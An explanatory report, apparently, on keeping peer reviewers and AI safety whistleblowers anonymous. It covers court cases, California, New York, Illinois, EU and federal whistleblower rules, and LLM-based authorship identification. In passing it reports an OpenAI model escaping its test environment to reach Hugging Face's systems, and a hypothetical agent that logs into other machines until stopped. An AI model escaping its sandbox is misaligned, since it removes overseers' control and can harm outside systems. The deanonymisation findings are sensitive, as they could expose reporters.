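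The trial judge overruled the NSCA's objections in a tentative ruling in *National Strength and Conditioning Association vs. Glassman* (2018). According to CrossFit's lawyer, the judge made the ruling final after a hearing in January. The NSCA had to hand over the reviewers' names by 26 January under a protective order, so CrossFit could see them but not publish them.

The two courts probably disagreed because the lawsuits were about different things. In the federal case, CrossFit had not explained how the reviewers were connected to the false advertising. In the state case, the NSCA was demanding damages from people who had called its review process corrupt, and they could defend themselves by showing that it was. A lawyer not involved in the case told Retraction Watch that the state ruling might not set a precedent, because courts were still applying the same balancing test.

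The federal court later penalized the NSCA nearly $4 million for its conduct during the litigation, not for refusing to name reviewers. Retraction Watch's *Crossfit wins $4 million sanction in lawsuit stemming from now-retracted paper* reports that in December 2019 the judge found the NSCA had destroyed documents and repeatedly resisted handing over relevant ones. Law360's *Crossfit, Inc. v. National Strength and Conditioning Association* quotes the judge complaining of "four years of obfuscation and, perhaps, perjury". The money covered legal fees, and the two sides had settled by January 2021, according to Morning Chalk Up's *Saga Ends as CrossFit Settles Legal Case with NSCA* (2021).

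The penalty casts some doubt on the 2015 decision, which relied partly on the NSCA's account of what it had disclosed. These reports don't show that the NSCA hid any reviewers' comments. But a court that protects a reviewer's name often has to trust the organisation holding it, and the NSCA turned out to be untrustworthy.

### Reviews in a discrimination case

Universities also use confidential reviews in deciding whether to give a professor tenure, a permanent post. In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor in its business school. She alleged discrimination by race, sex and national origin, and also that her department chairman had sexually harassed her and then written a negative letter about her. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such complaints, subpoenaed the university for her file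 and those of five men. The university withheld the confidential evaluations.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the EEOC. The university wanted judges to require the agency to show a special need for the peer review files, but the Court held that relevance was enough. Congress had given the agency a right to relevant evidence and had made no exception for peer review. The Court also thought that any proof of discrimination was likely to be in those files.

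The Court also doubted the university's prediction that evaluators would stop being candid. It conceded that some might, but said others might support their judgements with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. Both predictions were guesses. The ruling did not settle whether evaluators could stay anonymous, because the Court did not decide whether the university could black out their names before handing over the documents.

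The decision weakened some of the support for *Solarex*, in which Ross had drawn on lower-court rulings that protected tenure reviews. Journals have still won cases since then. In one, the judge could weigh Pfizer's needs against the journal's because Pfizer was a private company and no law entitled it to all relevant evidence. A journal would find it much harder to refuse a government agency with a statutory right of access.

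### Anonymous critics on PubPeer

Journal reviewers depend on an editor's promise of anonymity. On PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, people can comment anonymously without an editor's invitation. Fazlul Sarkar, a cancer researcher, lost a job offer from the University of Mississippi in 2014 after somebody alerted the university to PubPeer comments about images in his papers. He sued the unknown commenters for defamation and other wrongs, and subpoenaed PubPeer for information that would identify them. The subpoena covered about 30 comments.

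In March 2015, the trial judge ordered PubPeer to identify one commenter, according to *Sarkar v. Doe* by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that helped fight the subpoena. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in *Sarkar v. Doe* (2016) and protected the anonymity of all the commenters.

Unlike the federal courts, the Michigan court did not weigh need against harm. It required Sarkar to make reasonable efforts to notify the commenters, and it asked whether his claims would be legally valid if every fact he alleged were true. It concluded that they would not be. Public Citizen's *Michigan Court of Appeals Again Protects Online Anonymity* explains that Michigan requires people who sue for defamation to be unusually specific, and much of Sarkar's complaint did not quote the exact words he objected to. The comments he did quote were opinions about images that readers could compare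 for themselves, and the US Constitution protects such opinions. The court added that it might have decided differently if someone had falsely stated that an investigation had found him guilty.

Sarkar could continue with one claim, about a flyer that somebody had handed out at his university. He alleged that it falsely implied the Senate was investigating him. But PubPeer did not have to help him identify who was responsible, because its only connection to the flyer was a screenshot of a public web page.

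This protection suits critics whose evidence anyone can see. It would probably be weaker for someone who publicly accused a company using facts only insiders knew, because readers could not judge the accusation for themselves.

### A confidential warning to JAMA

*Gibbons v. GlaxoSmithKline, LLC* (2023), decided by the Appellate Court of Illinois, concerned whether to name a person who had acted more like someone making a safety report than like a reviewer. In September 2019, Lior Braunstein, a cancer doctor in New York, and his colleagues sent the medical journal *JAMA* a manuscript describing a possible association between certain cancers and ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac. One reviewer wanted it published urgently, and *JAMA* scheduled it for 10 January 2020.

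The day before, a person whom the court papers call "Government Official A" exchanged more than a dozen emails with *JAMA*'s editors about concerns with the paper. The editors pulled it that day. Braunstein learned of objections to his laboratory method and presumed they came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. He ran new tests with a newer method, and a revised paper appeared a year later in a sister journal, without the data on cancer diagnoses.

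Nathan Gibbons, one of thousands of people suing the makers and sellers of Zantac over cancer, wanted to know who had stopped the paper. His side told the court that it already had the reviewers' names and comments, so the reviewers had less secrecy than the official did.

*JAMA* at first refused even to list the emails. The trial judge ordered it to produce a list that omitted names and contents, and the appeal court agreed that this was proper. The list gave Gibbons the emails' times and subject lines and revealed for the first time that a government official was involved. A court can therefore protect a source's name and still release some useful clues.

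*JAMA* then claimed a peer review privilege. The appeal court held that no such privilege exists in Illinois common law, the law that judges make through their decisions, and left it to the legislature to create one. *JAMA* had also offered no evidence that the official had reviewed the paper.

An Illinois statute that protects journalists' sources kept the official's name secret. An earlier decision had treated *JAMA* as covered by the statute, and Gibbons did not dispute this. The statute protects the source of any information a journalist obtains, so it made no difference whether the official was a reviewer. But a court can override this journalist's privilege if the information is relevant, the person asking has exhausted all other sources, and disclosure is essential to protect a public interest. The trial judge thought Gibbons had done enough to overcome the privilege and ordered *JAMA*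 to hand over the emails.

The appeal court reversed that order for two reasons. Gibbons had to prove that Zantac caused his cancer, and knowing who had criticised a laboratory method would not make this more or less likely. He had also failed to try an obvious source. He suspected the FDA but had never asked it for the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Gibbons feared that a request would take years, but the judges said they might have decided differently if he had made one and the FDA had confirmed such a delay.

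The judges read the emails in private and found that blacking out the official's name would probably not hide who it was, so they also protected the editors' internal discussions. Their reasoning resembles the "intellectual signature" argument, but they had examined the documents themselves, whereas the Massachusetts judge had relied on the journal's description of the risk.

Like a safety reporter, the official had apparent inside knowledge and privately told an organisation about a problem at short notice. The organisation acted within hours. *JAMA* presumably knew who was writing, so the report was confidential rather than anonymous. A reviewer, by contrast, waits for an invitation and writes an assessment that the author will normally read.

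The protection was narrow. It depended on *JAMA* being a news publication, so an organisation that received warnings but published no news would need another legal basis. It also applied only to *JAMA*, and the judges pointed Gibbons towards the FDA, which they thought could easily find the emails from the details he had.

A confidential warning can also hold back safety information. This one delayed a paper that might have alerted patients to a dangerous drug. Gibbons argued that the government might have been suppressing the research. The court thought this implausible because the FDA asked for Zantac's withdrawal in April 2020. Braunstein could respond to the objection because *JAMA* told him roughly what it was, but he could not check whether the person who made it had an interest in the outcome.

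### Who asked, and what they got

| Case | Who wanted the information? | Why? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solarex*, 1988 | A company accused of infringing a patent | To find out whether a reviewer had leaked or circulated a manuscript | Name withheld, with no new privilege |
| *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, 1990 | A federal agency | To investigate alleged discrimination | University had to disclose the reviews. Court left open whether it could remove names |
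| *Bextra*, 2008 | A drug company that patients were suing | To challenge studies used against it | Reviewers' comments withheld. The company was not seeking names |
| *CrossFit v. NSCA*, 2015 | A company suing a rival publisher | To show that the reviewers were biased | Names withheld for the time being |
| *Sarkar v. Doe*, 2016 | A scientist suing his critics | To identify them | No commenter named |
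| *NSCA vs. Glassman*, 2018 | A company that the publisher was suing | To defend itself against a defamation claim | Names disclosed under a protective order |
| *Gibbons*, 2023 | A patient suing drug companies | To learn who had stopped a paper | Official's name and emails withheld |

In both cases where an institution had to give up its reviews or reviewers' names, it was a party to the dispute and its own conduct was in question. Publishers and websites that were not parties kept this information confidential every time. Being a party was not decisive, because the NSCA was a party in 2015 and still kept the names confidential for a while. It also mattered whether the people asking for a name could explain what it would prove, which Arco and Gibbons could not do convincingly.

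Seven decisions are too few to establish a rule, and they leave out journals that handed over names without contesting the request. But they suggest that confidentiality is safest when the organisation that holds the name has no stake in the dispute. A reviewer can't count on that organisation staying neutral. The volunteers who reviewed the CrossFit study lost their anonymity to CrossFit in a lawsuit that the journal's publisher had chosen to bring.

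## How can AI safety concerns be reported in confidence today?

Suppose Lena tests models for a large AI company in San Francisco. An unreleased model gives her detailed, accurate help making a nerve agent. Her manager thinks the result was a fluke and wants to release the model on schedule. Lena disagrees, but she does not want the company to know that she complained.

In late 2026 she has four main options:

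| Where she could go | Who learns her name? | What may she report? | What must happen next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her company's anonymous channel | Nobody, if it works as intended | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of California's AI law | The company updates her monthly and tells its directors quarterly |
| California's Attorney General | The Attorney General's staff, if she gives it | The same, plus other breaches of the law | Staff refer hotline calls to the right authority |
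| The European Union's AI Office | Nobody, if she reports anonymously | A breach of the EU's AI Act | She can follow the report's progress online |
| An independent advice service | Nobody | A question that leaves out company secrets | Experts answer, but nobody investigates |

A reviewer doesn't face this choice, because the editor approaches them and the journal's rules already apply. Lena's protection depends on where she works, what her job is and how much harm the model could do.

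### California's SB 53

The main law that helps Lena is SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Its whistleblower rules, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbid a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers or using a contract to prevent such reports.

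A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Lena almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague in marketing who saw the same test result probably would not.

Lena may report to a manager, to another covered employee with the authority to investigate, to the state Attorney General or to a federal authority. If her company has annual revenue above $500 million, it must also give her a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must then update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

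Her warning should therefore reach the board even if her manager wants to suppress it. But these rules do not require the company to delay the release or fix the model.

If a company identifies an employee who reported a safety concern and fires her, she can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can also grant her temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting.

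### Which findings are serious enough?

SB 53 protects Lena if she has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. (The test for using the anonymous channel is slightly easier to meet.)

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

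- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Here is how the definition would probably apply to some test results:

| Test result | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| The model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people in a railway station | Probably yes |
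| The model gives the same help with a poison that could kill 20 people at a dinner | No. Too few people would die |
| A criminal with no technical skill could use the model to shut down every hospital in a city | Probably not. A human would be directing the attack |
| The model gives wrong advice about drug doses, which could kill hundreds of patients over a year | No. The deaths would come from separate incidents, and the model would not be doing any of the three things |
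| An AI agent leaves its test environment and logs in to other machines until an engineer stops it | Unclear. It evaded control, but the reporter would also need grounds to believe that this could lead to harm on the required scale |

The exact numbers create a problem for Lena because a test can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not how many people someone would kill using that advice. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. It also calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented.

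Someone with a less serious finding may have another route. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Suppose Lena's company had promised to have outside experts check any worrying chemistry result, but skipped this step for the poison. That would break the law regardless of how many people the poison could kill, and California's general whistleblower statute would protect any employee who reported it to the government, including the colleague in marketing.

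### Gaps in the California law

SB 53 does not protect contractors. Suppose Omar runs the same tests as Lena, but as a contractor. According to the Institute for Law & AI, frontier companies often use contractors for this kind of work, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem. If Omar had worked full-time for the company for long enough, he might persuade a court that he was really an employee, but he could not be sure of that when deciding whether to report a concern.

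In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that was broader than SB 53 and would have covered contractors, advisers and board members (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). SB 53 can protect people before harm occurs if the foreseeable risk is large enough, so Winshell goes too far in stating that it protects them only afterwards.

Lena is also less anonymous than she may appear. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid her company from trying to identify her, and the Institute thinks companies will often be able to. The law also doesn't specify who should run the internal channel, so the company could choose its own lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company.

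Reporting to the Attorney General avoids that conflict, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* does not require the Attorney General's staff to keep the employee's name confidential. The law does exempt reports by covered employees from public records requests, so the company could not get her report that way. This is still much weaker protection than an editor's promise of anonymity to a reviewer.

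It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do with her report. The Institute points out that the office has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee would probably worry the company more.

### New York and Illinois

Omar would be better off in New York, even though the state's AI law contains no protection from retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes an anti-retaliation section in an early version of the bill. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include that section.

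AI workers in New York rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law. It has covered independent contractors as well as employees since 2022, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough, so the poison that could kill 20 people would easily qualify. The RAISE Act does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel or send monthly updates.

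Illinois combines the two approaches. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's whistleblower rules, including the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the 50-person threshold. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. But the state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activities pose a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of deaths, so the colleague in marketing could report the nerve agent result too.

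The Illinois law seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public records requests any covered employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about how the law fits with other legal duties. A court might well read the exemption as the legislature presumably meant it, but an employee who reports a concern can't be certain that it will.

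### The EU's reporting tool

The European Commission launched a reporting tool for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, at the end of November 2025. Users need a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models or certain AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

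Reports made through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* go to the Commission's AI Office. Reporters can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to send documents, check progress and answer questions. The inbox helps investigators only if the reporter logs in again, and many people who report anonymously at work never do.

The tool is for violations of the AI Act, so a frightening test result might not qualify unless the company also broke a rule in handling it. Members of the public can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must identify themselves.

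The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but it covers reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Anyone who used the EU's tool in the eight months between its launch and that date took a bigger risk.

An appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains how the EU rules apply to the company's own reporting channel. OpenAI may not reveal a reporter's name or identifying details outside a small authorised group without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. In that case, OpenAI must warn the reporter first if it legally can. This is close to what an editor promises a reviewer, but it also covers identifying details. EU law can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if they reasonably believe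 the public is in imminent danger.

Lena could probably send a report to the AI Office from San Francisco, but it is much less clear that European law would help her if her American employer then fired her.

### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects private-sector workers who report AI dangers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give a recent accident as an example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

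The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap, but it is still only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The defence bill was "almost done" when POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, reviewed its progress, but it is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

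Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, give the fullest analysis of it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They explain that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reported a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. These workers could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

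Gitau and colleagues also found weaknesses in the bill. It protects a warning about a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Lena's company could rerun her test once, call that an appropriate response and argue that the bill didn't protect her. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test models under an agreement with the developer, and people who report breaches of state laws such as SB 53.

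Two other proposals are at an earlier stage. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In October, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any company the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

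### When the company itself has to report

Lena has a right to report, but SB 53 does not require her to. Her company must tell the government about critical safety incidents, whether or not any employee complains. In California it has 15 days to do so, and in New York and Illinois it will have 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

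If a company reports an event, its employees may not have to come forward. In New York and Illinois, the report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so it doesn't have to name anyone.

But the duty would not cover Lena's discovery. A critical safety incident generally means that someone has already been harmed, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke deception. A nerve agent recipe in a laboratory test is neither. The Institute for Law & AI confirms that SB 53 does not require companies to report this kind of risk to the state's emergency office. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but they write these summaries themselves. The government may therefore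 depend on an employee to report a dangerous capability.

In California, an employee who has good reason to believe that their company missed its deadline for reporting an incident can report this as a breach of the law. The Institute thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

Laws in New York and Illinois will also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both laws require officials to limit who can see companies' reports about internal use of their models, but neither has a similar rule for the name of a person who reports an incident.

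### What companies promise

A company can offer more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers anyone who provides services to the company, including contractors like Omar. They may raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy doesn't require the possible harm to reach a minimum number of deaths.

OpenAI staff can report AI safety concerns in confidence through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it can ask questions through the system without learning who is answering. If reporters give their names, OpenAI shares them only with a few people who need to know. Staff may also go directly to an outside authority without telling the company.

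OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If Lena worked there and reported fraud, an investigator would gather documents, interview people and decide whether somebody had broken a rule. She would normally get an update within 30 days. If she reported the nerve agent result, the compliance team would ask experts whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. The team could send her concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people had already considered it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but its description of the process does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

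Lena would do better if she could show that someone had intentionally broken OpenAI's safety policies, because this counts as misconduct.

OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Companies must be free to criticise poor work, but the exception could also allow disguised retaliation.

In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

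The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites an edition of the index that found only OpenAI had done so, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy. Outsiders therefore could not assess these four companies' policies neutrally, which makes it difficult to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

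That finding is probably out of date for Anthropic. The Information reported that OpenAI's new policy followed similar steps by Anthropic. It also reported that a company it did not name had responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

A high score for a published policy would not show that the reporting channel works. When the appeal came out, none of the major AI companies published data on what happened to the reports they received.

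### Advice before reporting

Lena may not be sure that her result is dangerous enough to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, runs a free service called *Third Opinion* for people in this position. They can ask independent experts a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from.

Lena could ask how much a set of instructions must contain to give real help to someone making a nerve agent. She would not need to name her company or mention the model. AIWI would choose suitable experts with her, contact them and pass on their answers. *Launching Third Opinion* promises that AIWI shares a question only with the asker's consent, and that using the service does not oblige anyone to act on the answer.

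This is a little like peer review, except that the person asking the question is anonymous, rather than the experts. AIWI chooses the experts, as an editor chooses reviewers, but it does not know the asker's name, so it cannot vouch for her. That matters less here than in a safety report, because the experts are answering a general question and do not have to decide whether to believe an accusation.

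If the answers worry Lena, AIWI can put her in touch with organisations that give whistleblowers legally privileged advice, and help her find funding for it. AIWI warns that most insiders look for support far too late. A lawyer could tell her whether SB 53 covers her, and what she can safely disclose, before she sends a report she cannot take back.

Psst, another non-profit, offers an encrypted online "safe" where insiders can leave information. Its lawyers can then look for others who have noticed the same problem, so nobody has to come forward alone.

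These services can't force a company to act. They mainly help Lena find out whether her concern is serious, and whether and how the law would protect her, while her employer still has no reason to suspect her.

### How many people use these channels?

Hardly any figures exist on anonymous reporting by AI workers. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. AIWI had found fewer named cases in nearly a decade. Because AIWI selected the cases, they can't be used to estimate how many AI workers report anonymously or stay silent.

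The European Commission's description of the AI Office's tool gives no figures, nor do OpenAI's policy and AIWI's description of its services. California will probably be the first state to publish information, with anonymised summaries of incidents and employee reports due from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, but the two laws require them to cover incidents, not employee reports.

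Even good figures would be hard to interpret. If California received only three reports from AI employees in a year, it could mean that the companies were dealing with problems themselves, that few findings met the 50-person threshold, or that people like Lena did not trust the state with their names.

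## Can a reporter stay unidentified when few people know the facts?

Suppose Lena reports the nerve agent result through her company's anonymous channel, which attaches nothing to her report that could identify her. Apart from her manager, only Lena, Omar and two colleagues saw the result. If the manager reads the report, he can narrow down who wrote it to those four people.

Privacy researchers use the term "anonymity set" for everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, could have written a text. Taking Lena's name off her report does not make this set bigger. Tomas, who reviewed Mara's manuscript, is much harder to identify because the editor could have asked any of several hundred experts.

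### Four suspects

At first the manager has no idea who wrote the report, so he suspects each of the four equally, at 25%. After reading it, he judges that Lena is six times as likely as each of the others to write in this style. Because he suspected all four equally, he can give Lena six points and the others one point each. Lena has six of the nine points, so his suspicion of her rises to 67%.

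Other clues work in the same way, as long as they are independent of one another:

| What the manager knows | Calculation | Suspicion of Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Four people saw the result | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
| The style also points to Lena | 6 ÷ (6 + 3) | 67% |
| The style points to Lena, and two colleagues were away that week | 6 ÷ (6 + 1) | 86% |
| The style points to Lena, and her objections in a meeting make her three times likelier to report than each of the others | 18 ÷ (18 + 3) | 86% |

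If 400 people had seen the result, the same clue about style would raise suspicion of Lena to only 1.5%. So an author who thinks they recognise a reviewer's style is often guessing, while a manager with the same evidence may feel fairly sure.

A manager who feels sure he knows who wrote a report is also a danger to other people. If his suspect is 67% likely to be the reporter, there is a one in three chance that somebody else is. He does not need proof to sideline someone, so he could easily punish the wrong person.

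### Recognising a writer

Language models have recently become very good at identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but one of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

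The result depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. The researchers had it rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by people in the most familiar group, and none in the completely unfamiliar group. AI companies employ many researchers who publish papers, so Lena may well be exposed. If Omar has published nothing, he is probably safe from this method for now.

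An AI model that fails to identify a writer can still name people close to them. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 unpublished words. It could not name a friend of hers who had little writing online, but it guessed two of that friend's close friends, who belonged to the same chat channel. Piper suspects that people pick up the writing style of those around them. Inside a company, a wrong guess like this could throw suspicion on one of the writer's colleagues.

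An employer also starts with a short list, which should make identifying the reporter easier. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The model did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields than when they worked on similar problems. Lena's colleagues all work on the same tests, so the subject of her report would not identify her.

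Some models are hardly better than chance at identifying an author, even from a short list of candidates. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models, given only a text and the candidates' names, was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen. Guessing would give 33% and 7%. These models are weaker than Fable 5.2, so the result offers reporters only limited reassurance.

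The technical content of a review can help identify the reviewer, as can its writing style. At many conferences, reviewers also submit papers. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) presents a system that uses both content and style to try to match an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission. It was tested on 298 signed reviews from one platform, with the names removed. From a typical pool of 414 submissions, the system put the right one in its top ten for 63% of reviews, compared with 5% by chance. This supports the "intellectual signature" argument that the medical journal made against Pfizer.

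Wang and Luo then had an AI model rewrite the reviews in neutral academic English. The system still ranked the right submission in its top ten for 50% of the rewritten reviews. Rewriting removed much of the evidence about style but almost none about what the reviewer knew. Lena has a worse version of this problem, because the purpose of her report is to share what she knows about the test.

### What the employer already has

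The models in these studies could use only published writing or what they had learned in training. An employer can compare a report with years of its staff's messages and documents. It may also have records of who opened a file, attended a meeting or belonged to the channel where people discussed a result. Each record can shrink the anonymity set, but the records may also mislead, since someone who heard about the nerve agent test over lunch would not appear in them.

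The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* relays a report from The Information, based on one unnamed source. According to that source, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team feeds it into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether the system has ever caught anyone.

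That account is about leaks to the press, and it does not suggest that OpenAI has used the system on safety reports. But a company could do so with very little extra work. OpenAI's promise that it cannot see the metadata of an anonymous report would not protect the reporter from this, because the identifying clues are in the text.

Lena could keep the text of her report from her manager by sending it to an outside intermediary, such as the Attorney General. The manager might still work out that somebody had complained when officials started asking about chemistry tests. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a theoretical economics paper, treats this as the central difficulty. According to its abstract, acting on a report gives the accused person information they can use to target their threats. If the authority responds too readily, people stop reporting.

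### Removing details and waiting

An intermediary can de-identify a report before passing it on, as aviation's reporting schemes do. This protects Lena only if it removes enough to make the anonymity set larger. Here are three versions of her report, with invented numbers:

| What the intermediary passes on | Who could have known | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday, the model gave working instructions for a particular nerve agent in the third run of a chemistry test | 4 people | Rerun that test |
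| An unreleased model recently gave dangerous help with chemistry | 60 people | Rerun every recent chemistry test |
| An AI company has found a dangerous capability | Thousands of people | Almost nothing |

The middle version is probably the best compromise. It reduces suspicion of Lena to less than 2% and still allows a determined investigator to find the problem. But it leaves out that her manager dismissed the result, which the directors would want to know.

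Even careful editing can leave in details that identify someone. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent with web access try to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research. They estimate that it identified nine correctly and named the wrong person for two. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

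Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, also found that people could be re-identified from supposedly anonymized text. They tried differential privacy, a stronger method that adds a measured amount of randomness so that the result reveals little about any one person. It reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

Rewriting a report in different words removes less detail. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used a model's own reasoning about who wrote a news article to guide the rewriting, which made authors harder to identify without changing the meaning. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of private peer reviews, the accuracy of two other authorship tests fell from about 41% to about 15%. An intermediary should probably do this routinely. For Lena, though, it could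 at best cancel the clue about style and bring suspicion of her back down to 25%, because four people saw the result.

Waiting can help a reporter stay unidentified. If the company circulates a summary of the test to 40 people next month, a report sent afterwards could have come from any of them, as long as it contains only information from the summary. A delay also makes it harder to connect the report with a particular meeting or argument.

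Delaying a report to protect its source works reasonably well for a past accident from which other companies could learn, but badly for Lena, whose manager wants to release the model on schedule. The state laws give companies only 24 hours to report the most urgent incidents, so it would be hard to defend an intermediary that held an equally urgent warning for a month.

### Adding false reports

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) propose another approach in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. They argue that an authority should deliberately blur the connection between what people report and what it does. If it sometimes acts when nobody has complained, its action no longer proves that somebody did.

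A reporter's identity is easiest to protect when the report is an answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they have seen a dangerous test result that managers ignored. Ten answer yes and 90 answer no, but the computer randomly changes 20% of the no answers to yes. That adds 18 false reports, so the company has 28 people recorded as answering yes. If the list leaks, the chance that any given person on it actually answered yes is 10 ÷ 28, or 36%.

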